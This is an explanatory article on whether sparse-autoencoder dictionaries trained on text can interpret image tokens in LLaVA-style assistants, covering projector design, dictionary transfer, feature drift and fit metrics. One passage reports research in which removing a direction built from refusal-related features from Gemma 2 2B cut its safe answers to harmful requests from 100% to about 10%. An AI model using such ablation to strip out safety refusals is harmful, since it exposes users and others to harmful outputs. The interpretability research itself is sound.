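# Applying language-model sparse autoencoders to image tokens in LLaVA-style assistants

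## What are image tokens, and what is a text dictionary?

A vision-language assistant is a chatbot that accepts pictures along with text. LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), a widely copied open design, turns each picture into a series of vectors and places them among the word vectors in the input to a language model that first learned from text alone. Each of these picture vectors is an image token. To find out what the language model does with image tokens, researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool from the study of text models. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set. A text dictionary is an SAE trained only on a language model's internal vectors for text. Whether it can be used to interpret an image token depends on how the assistant turns pictures into vectors and on what the dictionary learned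 to do.

### One photograph, from pixels to answer

A LLaVA-style assistant first converts an uploaded image to a fixed square size and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. At 224 pixels a side, this makes 16 × 16 = 256 patches, which *Bootstrapping SparseFormers from Vision Foundation Models* (2023) gives as typical for LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5, the improved version presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses 336 pixels a side, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

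A vision encoder then converts each patch into a vector. LLaVA uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch of sofa may also contain information about the dog. In LLaVA-1.5, each patch vector has 1,024 numbers, while the language model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, as the fine-tuning settings in *OnceSelect* (2026) show. The patch vectors come from CLIP's second-to-last layer.

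A small trained map, the projector, bridges the two sizes. In the original model, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the projector is a single matrix $W$:

$$H = W \cdot Z$$

Here $Z$ holds the patch vectors and $H$ the image tokens, which have the same length as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network, which improved scores modestly. In a 7-billion-parameter model at 224 pixels, Liu and colleagues found that the change raised the score on MME, a test of visual perception, from 1323.8 to 1355.2, and accuracy on the question-answering set GQA from 46.8 to 47.3. A linear map performs almost as well, which matters because some of the dictionary experiments use one.

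The image tokens join the input sequence alongside the vectors for the words of the question, and the language model applies the same weights to both. A word token starts as one row of a fixed table with an entry for each vocabulary item, but the projector can put an image token anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space. Each position in the sequence draws only on itself and the positions before it, so if the picture precedes the question, the model computes the same vectors for the image tokens whatever the user asks.

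Every layer of the language model adds something to the vector at each position. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation steps, the update at layer $l$ is

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP sublayer, which processes each position separately. Later layers have no other channel through which to receive the work of earlier ones, a point that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) make in *Gemma Scope*. After twenty layers, the vector at an image position is the projected patch plus twenty layers' worth of additions, and the term "image token" covers these later states too. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next word. It picks one,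 appends it and repeats until the answer is complete.

### Two stages of training

LLaVA's developers started from a vision encoder and a language model that already worked, and taught them to cooperate in two stages.

The first stage trains only the projector, while the vision encoder and the language model stay frozen. The system learns to caption pictures, and LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 of them. Liu and colleagues compare this stage to training a visual tokenizer compatible with the frozen language model.

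The second stage is visual instruction tuning, which trains the model on images paired with instructions and answers. It updates both the projector and the language model, and only the vision encoder stays frozen. LLaVA-1.5 uses 665,000 examples in this stage. About 158,000 are conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises that a text-only GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates. Most of the rest come from academic question-answering and region-description datasets, and some 40,000 are text conversations with no image. On eight A100 processors, the first stage takes about 6 hours and the second about 20, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

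In both stages the training loss counts only the words of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{answer}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{image},\ \text{instruction},\ \text{earlier answer words})$$

The training objective has no term for the image positions themselves. The vector for a patch of dog doesn't have to resemble the vector for the word "dog" at any layer, as long as later positions can extract the relevant information from it. If image tokens do resemble text, the objective has produced that resemblance only indirectly.

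The second stage also makes a text dictionary harder to reuse, because the dictionary describes the language model as it was before its weights changed. Venhoff, Torr, Nanda and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* by keeping the language model frozen throughout and training only a linear projector. Their dictionary therefore still matches the language model they study, but their assistant isn't quite a standard LLaVA.

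Another obstacle is that LLaVA-1.5 runs on Vicuna v1.5, a chat model from the Llama 2 family, while the large public dictionaries were trained on newer models. But *LLaVA-MORE* (2025) applies the two-stage recipe to several newer language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which all have public dictionaries.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in the residual stream rarely has one clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, a working hypothesis with known exceptions. It says that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space, and that the overlap between directions is tolerable because only a few concepts are active at once. If this holds well enough, we should be able to recover the directions by searching for a large set of them that can rebuild any activation using only a few at a time.

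An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, the encoder computes a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the residual stream, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ gives its strength for the current token. A direction, together with the rule for when it activates, is a feature. The training loss balances accuracy against brevity:

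$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on using many features, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. In early SAEs, $S$ was the sum of the entries (the L1 penalty), and in some later ones it was the number of non-zero entries (the L0 penalty).

The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active, and three versions of it matter for the image experiments:

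- ReLU sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest alone, so that the penalty has to do the work of keeping the list short.
- Top-K keeps the $K$ largest entries and zeroes all others, which makes a penalty unnecessary.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) adapted to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, keeps an entry at full strength if it exceeds a learned threshold for that feature and zeroes it otherwise.

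The choice of activation function makes little difference to how interpretable the features are on ordinary text, but it matters more on unfamiliar input. A strict Top-K dictionary never activates more than $K$ features, however unusual the vector. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the number of active features can rise or fall sharply, which is itself a sign that the vector doesn't fit the dictionary.

### Where the labels come from

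Training gives each feature a direction but no name. To name the features, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages in which each feature is most active, and have another language model describe what those passages have in common. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the 20 most strongly activating contexts for each feature they examined. GPT-4o returned a short description and a score from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). They did this for 768 features from three layers, checked some by hand, and found that about 10% had no interpretation.

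Anyone can look up descriptions of this kind for the Gemma and Llama dictionaries on the website Neuronpedia, where one feature is labeled "terms and concepts related to birds".

Even for text, these labels are limited because they summarise only a feature's strongest activations, and He et al. concede that a feature may behave differently when it is weakly active. The bird label also summarises only text passages, so applying it to an image position assumes that the feature means the same thing there. That may well be true of a particular feature, but the labelling procedure does not test it.

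### The public dictionaries

Most of the later experiments use text dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a suite from Google DeepMind, or Llama Scope, a suite from a group centred on Fudan University. Both suites cover the residual stream after every layer of their main models, as well as the outputs of individual sublayers.

| | Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Llama Scope (He and colleagues) |
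|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; a few layers of 27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layers | all 26 (2B) and all 42 (9B) | all 32 |
| Features per dictionary | 16,384 to about 1 million | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Activation rule | JumpReLU | Top-K in training, then a threshold |
| Training text | same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 1, mostly English | SlimPajama (web pages, books, code, papers) |

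Llama Scope trained its dictionaries with $K = 50$, then replaced the Top-K rule with a threshold set so that 50 features are active on average over the training text. In the narrower dictionaries, that is 50 out of 32,768, or about 0.15%. The threshold doesn't fix the count for each token, so an image token can activate an abnormal number of features.

A wider dictionary can give more specific readings. In one layer of Llama Scope, the wider dictionary has a feature for Brexit alone, while the closest match in the narrower ones is a general feature for historical movements. Similarly, a picture of a rare dog breed might only get a label about animals because the dictionary has no more specific feature.

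How well a dictionary works also depends on the text it was trained on. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different kinds of text, it did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, and they suspect this is because its training data was mostly English. If unfamiliar languages already reduce performance, we can't assume it will work well on photographs.

Both suites come mainly from the base versions of their models. Assistants often build on the chat versions, but the dictionaries carry over with little loss. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) applies an older and smaller set, made for the first-generation Gemma 2B, to a LLaVA-style model from Intel. That set uses a ReLU rule and has 16,384 features per dictionary. Google later released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according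 to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

### Why reuse one at all

The obvious alternative is to train a new dictionary on the assistant itself, with image positions included. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this would take a prohibitive amount of computation. They note that Gemma Scope took about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and they estimate that new labels for Gemma-2-2B alone would take around half a million requests to a language model. That is roughly one request per feature, since 26 layers of 16,384 features make about 426,000.

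The computing half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because the GPT-3 comparison covers the whole Gemma Scope project, with more than 400 dictionaries in the main release and 4 to 16 billion tokens of text for each. Someone with a narrower question needs far less computing. *Line of Sight* (2025), for example, reports five dictionaries for the middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, trained on 1.5 billion image and text tokens. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes a middle course by starting from Llama Scope and adapting it to LLaVA-MORE with 50,000 image-question pairs.

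The better reason to use a text dictionary is that its features already have labels. A new dictionary has none, and features of pictures are hard to name. Kravets and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on photographs of dogs. It could stand for dogs in general, one breed, or something the dogs are doing, and the pictures alone may not be enough to tell which. Using the same dictionary for text and images also makes it possible to check directly whether the feature that activates on the word "dog" activates on a picture of a dog. With dictionaries trained separately on text and images, one would first have to find a way to match their entries.

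When an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B is given the same photograph of the dog, the picture occupies 576 positions at the output of each layer, with 4,096 numbers at each position. Llama Scope has a dictionary for each of these layers. Its encoder only multiplies, adds and applies a threshold, so it accepts any vector of the right length and has no output that means "this is not text". For a patch on the dog's ear, the dictionary might return about fifty features, including one labelled as being about dogs, and a rebuilt vector close to the original. It might instead return several hundred features about punctuation and contract law, and a rebuilt vector far from the original. The dictionary's training data contained no image positions, so what does it return for them?

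## Why expect a text dictionary to work on image tokens at all?

The evidence that a text dictionary might work on image tokens is indirect. Dictionaries often keep working after the language model they were trained on is fine-tuned, and a single linear map can turn image features into inputs that a language model trained only on text can use. Both findings are reasonably well supported, but it is less clear how much they imply about image tokens.

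### Dictionaries after fine-tuning

The simplest test is to splice a dictionary trained on a base model into the chat version. At one layer, the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and the model finishes its computation from there. The experimenter then measures how much this raises the model's cross-entropy loss (the average of $-\log p$ for the actual next token).

Researchers ran this test in 2024 at layer 16 of Mistral-7B, with one dictionary trained on the base model and another on the chat model. On ordinary text, the chat model's loss rose from 1.70 to 1.78 with its own dictionary, 1.80 with the base model's dictionary, and 10.37 with the activation set to zero. By this measure, the two dictionaries are nearly interchangeable. The much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

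The base dictionary did worse on other measures from the same runs. It explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, against 69.2% for the chat dictionary, and used 126 active features per token, against 101. So a noticeably poorer reconstruction can still preserve a model's predictions.

These figures also exclude activations with an unusually large norm (the length of the vector). Such activations made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from newlines and the marker that opens a sequence. But a dictionary trained on the other model reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread through the rest of the computation. Training the base dictionary further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed this and made the dictionary about as good as a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million.

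On the first-generation Gemma 2B, transfer failed outright, apparently because chat tuning had changed that model's weights far more than usual. A follow-up experiment applied a base dictionary for the same model to a version tuned for chat and then on Python code. The variance explained fell from 0.97 to −10.27. A negative value means the error exceeds the variance, here by a factor of about eleven, so predicting the average activation every time would have been far more accurate. For Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics, the base dictionary still explained 58% of the variance.

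The follow-up also correlated each feature's activations in the base model with its activations in the tuned one. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the sampled Gemma features still scored above 0.8. This could be noise, but it suggests that some features may stay usable even when the dictionary's overall reconstruction is worthless.

The Gemma failure matters here because Intel's LLaVA-style model also uses first-generation Gemma. If that model started from the chat version, its text dictionary may have been a poor fit even before images were involved. The newer models with public dictionaries look safer. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at three depths each. They trained their own Top-K dictionaries on the base models, with 65,536 features and $K =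 100$, and measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the reconstruction error divided by the activation variance.

Galichin and colleagues separated two changes that usually come together. When they gave the base model chat conversations instead of web text, FVU rose by about 5%. When they then switched to the chat model on the same conversations, it rose by another 2 to 3%. The transferred dictionaries ended up about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models, even though the chat dictionaries had only a quarter as much training data. The transferred dictionaries barely degraded on the Qwen 2.5 models, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

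For image tokens, the separate effects of the two changes matter more than their total. Changing the input worsened the dictionary's results about twice as much as changing the model did, and both kinds of input in that experiment were text.

### The same features in new roles

A dictionary can also rebuild the chat model's activations well while using different features to do it. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift: fine-tuning changes when existing features activate, and mostly doesn't create new ones. To look for it, they ran identical text through the base and chat versions of each model and kept the 13 to 17% of tokens on which the two activations diverged most. For each of these tokens they compared the sets of active features:

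$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. With 100 active features on each side, that means roughly 18 to 67 are shared. The measure probably overstates the change somewhat, because it gives the weakest feature in the top 100 the same weight as the strongest, and weak features can easily move in or out of the top 100.

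A case study on refusal in Gemma 2 2B gives stronger evidence. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features of the base dictionary whose activation rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. The two lists shared only 5 features. The researchers then combined each list into a single direction and removed it from the chat model's activations while the model answered harmful requests. Removing the chat list's direction cut the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base list's direction cut it only to about 70%. So features already in the base dictionary had taken on a new role in the chat model.

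Other work on Gemma 2 2B supports the same conclusion. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but learns one shared dictionary for two models. Some features in earlier crosscoders seemed to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces many of these to a flaw in the training loss, which can make a concept look unique to the chat model when both models have it.

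Drift can make a dictionary's labels wrong even when reconstruction still works. An old dictionary can rebuild the new activations if the old directions still span them. But a feature that now activates on something else keeps its old label, so a low reconstruction error on image tokens would not show whether the labels fit the picture.

### A linear map from pictures to text

The other reason for optimism is the projector. Linear maps can carry over a great deal between two language models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used an affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) to move a dictionary's weights from one language model to another of a different size. If vision encoders organise concepts similarly to language models, a linear projector might place image tokens where text features can already detect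 them.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested how well a linear map could turn image features into inputs for a language model. Their method, LiMBeR, froze a vision encoder and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and trained only the matrix between them, on about 3 million captioned pictures. Because only the matrix could change, any success had to depend on structure that the two models already had.

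The three image encoders differed in how much linguistic supervision they received. CLIP was trained on full captions, NF-ResNet on image categories, which are words arranged in a hierarchy, and BEIT on images alone, by filling in masked patches. The caption score is CIDEr-D, which is higher when a caption contains informative words that also appear in human captions. The "blind" model answers questions without any image.

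| Vision encoder | Caption score on COCO | Question accuracy, no examples given | Question accuracy, four examples given | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | – | 20.6% | 37.0% | – |
| NF-ResNet, random weights | 4.8 | 25.3% | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 24.9% | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 27.6% | 39.2% | 43% |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 33.3% | 40.3% | 59% |

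With CLIP, the linear map did about as well as a system in which Merullo and colleagues also tuned the image encoder and added trainable layers to GPT-J. That system scored 47.5 on captions and 41.5% on questions with four examples.

The question-answering averages are harder to interpret. With no examples given, even an untrained encoder beat the blind model, so part of the gain over the blind model is unrelated to what is in the picture. With four examples, CLIP's lead over the blind model shrank to about 3 points on average, but the difference varied widely by question type. On questions beginning "what animal is", CLIP reached 63.6% and the blind model 10.2%, while on "how many" questions CLIP did worse than the blind model.

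BEIT is the most interesting case because it was trained without language. Its captions were far better than those from random weights, but with four examples it answered questions less accurately than the blind model. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT transfers coarse visual properties and struggles with exact categories. When its captions named the wrong animal, that animal was usually closely related to the right one, averaging 0.8 on a similarity scale based on a hierarchy of word meanings. That average is less impressive than it sounds, since a random baseline in their per-animal results mostly lies between 0.71 and 0.80. Better evidence comes from a version of BEIT further trained to classify images, whose caption score jumped to 51.0. How well a linear map works seems to depend heavily on whether the vision encoder has learned word-like categories.

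All of these scores measure the text GPT-J produces, not what the image tokens look like inside it. Merullo and colleagues also compared the vision encoders with GPT-J directly. They checked whether animals that the encoders represent similarly also have similar caption vectors in GPT-J, and found very little correlation. They take this as a shortcoming of the comparison method, but it still means that good captions are weak evidence for similar geometry.

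### Where the translation happens

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied where the BEIT version of LiMBeR converts image information into words, starting with the projector's output. For 1,000 photographs, they found the five vocabulary items closest to each image token by cosine similarity, then did the same for random vectors. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text fits a picture, averaged 19.17 for the words from real image tokens and 19.22 for those from random vectors. Nouns that people used for the same pictures scored 27.89. For one patch in a photograph of a snowboarder, the nearest vocabulary items included "oily", "cement" and "Caribbean".

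Since the projector does not turn patches into words, the translation must happen inside the language model. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for it in the MLP sublayers, where each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. They multiplied each neuron's activation at an image position by the gradient of the logit for the caption's first noun, which roughly estimates how much the neuron contributed to that noun. They then passed the top neurons' output vectors through the model's final word-prediction step to see which words each neuron promotes. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, and many promoted words that suited the picture. For example, a neuron in layer 14 responds to horses and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

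Some of that agreement follows from the method, because a neuron chosen for raising the probability of "horse" will tend to promote horse-like words. Two other checks don't have this problem. The neurons were most active on the patches that showed the object, and their activity covered its outline better than that of random neurons from the same layers. Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

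The best reason to expect a text dictionary to be of some use on image tokens is that GPT-J has neurons, learned from text alone, that add word-related directions to the residual stream at image positions. A dictionary trained on the residual stream for text may well have features for the same directions. But the evidence comes from a single model, and Schwettmann and colleagues did not apply a dictionary to it.

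### What neither finding covers

Chat tuning changes a model's weights, but the input is still text, so every activation that the transferred dictionaries had to reconstruct started as a row of the token embedding table. Image tokens come from the projector instead. When the projector is a single matrix from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, its outputs lie in a subspace with at most a quarter of the model's dimensions, and the directions that carry the image information could be ones that text rarely uses.

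A text dictionary could still work on image tokens that are far from every entry in the word embedding table. Residual-stream dictionaries are trained on a layer's output, where text activations already include information from context. A patch could also combine several concepts that a dictionary could separate, even if the patch has no sensible nearest word. The test on GPT-J's inputs rules out a simple word-for-patch translation, but not these possibilities.

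Differences in norm could also cause trouble. Suppose that image tokens have three times the norm of text tokens at some layer. Ignoring the bias, every encoder output triples too, so in a JumpReLU dictionary a feature that would have reached only 40% of its threshold now passes it. Many features could then activate on a patch because of its norm alone. In the chat-model experiments, the experimenters could discard the activations with abnormal norms because there were so few. That wouldn't work if the image tokens were the abnormal ones, because 576 image tokens make up 92% of the sequence when the question is 50 tokens long.

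Even a successful translation inside the model might leave the dictionary with a large error. The vector that the projector produced stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. Write the activation at an image position as $t + r$, where $t$ is the part that text features can express and $r$ is the rest. If the dictionary rebuilds $t$ perfectly and misses $r$, the error as a share of the squared length is

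$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert t + r \rVert^2}$$

When the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, the reconstruction loses half of the squared length, even though every feature the dictionary identifies is correct. A poor reconstruction can therefore come with good labels, and drift can produce a good reconstruction with bad labels.

A standard LLaVA gives the language model a new kind of input and also fine-tunes the model, whereas with a frozen language model only the input is new. In that case, if GPT-J is a guide, a text dictionary should fit image tokens badly near the input and better once the middle layers have added word-like directions. Venhoff and colleagues looked for this pattern in a frozen Gemma model.

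## How is the fit measured, and what can mislead?

Researchers measure how well image tokens fit a text dictionary by passing the tokens' activations through it and comparing the results with those for ordinary text. This comparison can mislead because several of the usual metrics depend on an activation's norm as well as its direction, and image tokens often have unusual norms.

### The procedure

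The test has six steps, which the experimenter repeats at every layer:

1. Choose a dictionary made for the same language model, the same layer and the same point within the layer.
2. Run the assistant on a set of images and store the activations at the image positions.
3. Encode each activation, which gives a list of feature strengths.
4. Decode the list, which gives the rebuilt activation.
5. Score the result.
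6. Do the same for text tokens at the same layer.

Matching a dictionary to the right activations is easy to get wrong. Lieberum and colleagues number layers from zero, so the layer 0 dictionary in Gemma Scope belongs to the output of the first layer, while some software uses index 0 for the input embeddings. Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 dictionaries in all. Several can share a layer and a width but differ in how many features they typically activate, so layer and width alone don't identify one. Lieberum and colleagues also divided the activations by a fixed number during training and then built that number into the weights, so users can feed in raw activations. If a dictionary was trained on scaled activations but lacks this adjustment, users have to do the same division each time.

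For the comparison in the last step, Venhoff and colleagues took 5,000 examples from the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data, each with an image, a question and an answer. They turned each example into a text that opens with "Consider the following information:", followed by the answer and then the question. The text contains the facts that the picture would have given, so a difference in fit is less likely to come from the subject matter. They also scored the text tokens that accompany the image in the normal prompt.

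Text and image tokens can still differ in position. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error on text starts close to zero and rises over the sequence before levelling off. A short text has a larger share of its tokens in the early, low-error positions than a picture with 256 image tokens. This difference probably explains little of a large gap in error between text and images, and comparing tokens at the same positions would remove its effect.

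### Error and unexplained variance

The reconstruction error at layer $l$ is the mean squared distance between the $N$ activations and their rebuilt versions:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

Some software also averages over the entries of each vector, which makes the number 4,096 times smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. Values from different code may therefore not be comparable.

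The formula is also sensitive to norm. If the dictionary's error is 30% of a token's norm, a token with norm 10 has an error of length 3 and a squared error of 9. A token with norm 100 has the same relative error, but its error has length 30 and its squared error is 900.

FVU corrects for this by dividing by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU}_l = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

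Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. The variance explained is $1 - \text{FVU}$.

For image tokens, FVU depends heavily on which mean is used in the formula. Suppose the image tokens form a cluster whose centre is 30 units from zero, each token lies 10 units from that centre, and the dictionary's error is 5 units. FVU is then 25/100, or 25%, using the image tokens' own mean, but 25/(900 + 100), or 2.5%, using a text mean near zero. The first figure is usually more useful because it reflects how well the dictionary preserves the differences between patches, rather than the offset they all share.

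Venhoff et al. and Kravets et al. both plot the raw error $E_l$ rather than FVU, so readers need to account for norms when interpreting their graphs.

### The active fraction

The active fraction is the average number of non-zero features per token, divided by the number of features $M$ in the dictionary:

$$S_l = \frac{1}{M} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) \rVert_0$$

$\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries. An active fraction of 0.0048 in a dictionary of 16,384 features means 0.0048 × 16,384 ≈ 79 active features per token on average. Counts are easier to compare than fractions when dictionaries differ in width, since the same 79 features would be 0.0006 of a dictionary with 131,072 features.

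The count of non-zero entries must use the encoder's output $f(x_i)$, because the reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$ has as many entries as the original activation and almost none of them is exactly zero. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so counting the reconstruction's entries would give 2,304/16,384 ≈ 0.14 for every token at every layer. Read literally, the formula in Venhoff and colleagues' paper counts the reconstruction's entries, but this is probably a notation error, since the caption of their graph describes the fraction of non-zero feature activations. Kravets and colleagues write the formula with the encoder.

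Both papers call this quantity "sparsity", although a higher value means a less sparse code. Kravets and colleagues also use the word in its ordinary sense, so an image token they describe as having "low feature sparsity" has a high $S_l$ in their graphs.

### The effect on the answer

Error and active fraction do not show whether the rebuilt activation still works in the model. The splicing test from the chat-model experiments does. Its result can be the simple rise in loss, $L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}$, which Lieberum and colleagues use as their main measure, or the share of the loss recovered:

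$$\text{LR} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

$L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after removing the activation, usually by setting it to zero. In the test on the Mistral-7B chat model, the base dictionary recovered (10.37 − 1.80)/(10.37 − 1.70), or 98.8%, and the chat dictionary recovered 99.1%. These percentages make the fit look better than it is, because a language model with a whole layer set to zero predicts so badly that nearly any sensible reconstruction scores close to 100%.

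One would splice in the reconstruction only at the image positions and measure the loss on the answer. The choice of baseline then matters even more, because a model can guess part of many answers from the question alone. Suppose the answer's loss is 1.0 normally and 1.4 with the reconstruction. If replacing every image token with the average image token raises the loss to 1.8, the dictionary has recovered 50% of that increase. If setting the image tokens to zero raises it to 5.0, the same dictionary has recovered 90%.

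Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Kravets and colleagues use loss recovered as a measure of fit. It would be useful because reconstruction error weights all directions equally, while the answer may depend on only a few of them. On text, Lieberum and colleagues found that when base dictionaries were applied to the chat version of Gemma 2, FVU looked worse than the change in loss. They speculate that chat tuning adds features with little influence on the next word. Fine texture in an image patch could similarly raise the error even though no answer depends on it.

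### The match rate

The match rate concerns the labels. For each of $J$ pictures, the experimenter finds the three features with the highest activation at any image position and asks a judging model whether their labels fit:

$$\text{MR}_l = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_{k \in T_l(j)} m(k, j)$$

$T_l(j)$ is the set of three features for picture $j$ at layer $l$, and $m(k, j)$ is 1 if the judge accepts the label of feature $k$ for that picture and 0 otherwise. A picture counts as a match if the judge accepts at least one of the three labels. Venhoff and colleagues ran this on 1,000 examples with GPT-4o as the judge and required a strong match with a concept in the image. Kravets and colleagues also used 1,000 examples, but with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as the judge, so the absolute rates in the two papers are not directly comparable.

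The match rate can be high even when many activations make no sense. If 79 features are active on each of 256 image tokens, a picture produces about 20,000 activations, and the match rate is based on only three of them. It also doesn't depend on where a feature activates, so a "cat" feature on a patch of wallpaper counts as a match if there is a cat elsewhere in the picture.

Using three labels also raises the match rate expected by chance. If the judge accepts an irrelevant label 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the match rate for irrelevant features is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. If it accepts one 20% of the time, the match rate is 49%.

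### Traps and controls

Six problems are serious enough to change how a result reads:

| Trap | What it distorts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Norms differ by layer and by token type | Raw error; active fraction in ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries | FVU for each layer and token type; rescaling |
| Gemma multiplies its input embeddings by a constant | Comparisons at the model's input | Measure image and text tokens after the multiplication |
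| A few tokens have enormous norms | Raw error, FVU and the choice of top features | Outlier filtering; medians |
| Top-K fixes the number of active features | Active fraction | A dictionary with a threshold |
| Some features activate on nearly everything | Match rate | Frequency filters |
| The judge accepts broad labels | Match rate | Scoring the labels against mismatched images |

### Large norms

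Most current language models normalise the input to each sublayer but add its output to the residual stream without normalising the sum. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that activation norms therefore tend to grow with depth. Raw reconstruction error can then rise from one layer to the next even if each layer's dictionary loses the same share of every activation.

The difference between images and text can be larger still. In LLaVA-1.5, Li and colleagues measured a mean norm of 39.96 (standard deviation 45.58) for image tokens after the projector, and 1.08 for text embeddings. The mean squared norm of the image tokens is then about 3,670 (the squared mean plus the variance). If text norms vary little, that is roughly 3,000 times the figure for text, and a dictionary that lost the same share of both would have a raw squared error larger by the same factor on images.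 Other assistants have much smaller gaps, such as 4.78 against 0.85 in KimiVL, so no single correction factor works for all of them.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (*LatentLens*, 2026) trained projectors between three vision encoders and three frozen language models, then compared the norms of image and text tokens across the language models' layers. Image tokens had larger norms in all nine combinations, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The largest norms exceeded 100,000 in some combinations with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B but stayed around 1,000 with OLMo 7B. Comparing raw errors between assistants built on different language models is therefore risky.

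Krojer and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest norms had larger values across all dimensions, rather than a few extreme entries. A natural check is therefore to shrink each image token to the typical norm of text tokens at that layer and encode it again. The model's sublayers normalise their input, so the rescaled token gives them almost the same information as the original, but the dictionary does not normalise its input. If an image token activates 1,000 features before rescaling and 80 after, most of the excess came from its norm.

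Norm can also affect the image token's real progress through the model. Because of the normalisation, Li and colleagues argue, each layer adds an update of similar size to every token, whatever the token's norm. They give the resulting rotation $\theta$ as

$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h \rVert + C\cos\phi}$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the token's norm, $C$ the length of the update and $\phi$ the angle between the two. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a token of norm 1 by 79 degrees and a token of norm 40 by only 7. Real updates don't all have the same size or angle, but in the assistants they tested, image tokens did change direction more slowly than text tokens from layer to layer. FVU corrects the scale of the error, but it can't remove this effect, which could itself delay the point at which image tokens start to resemble text.

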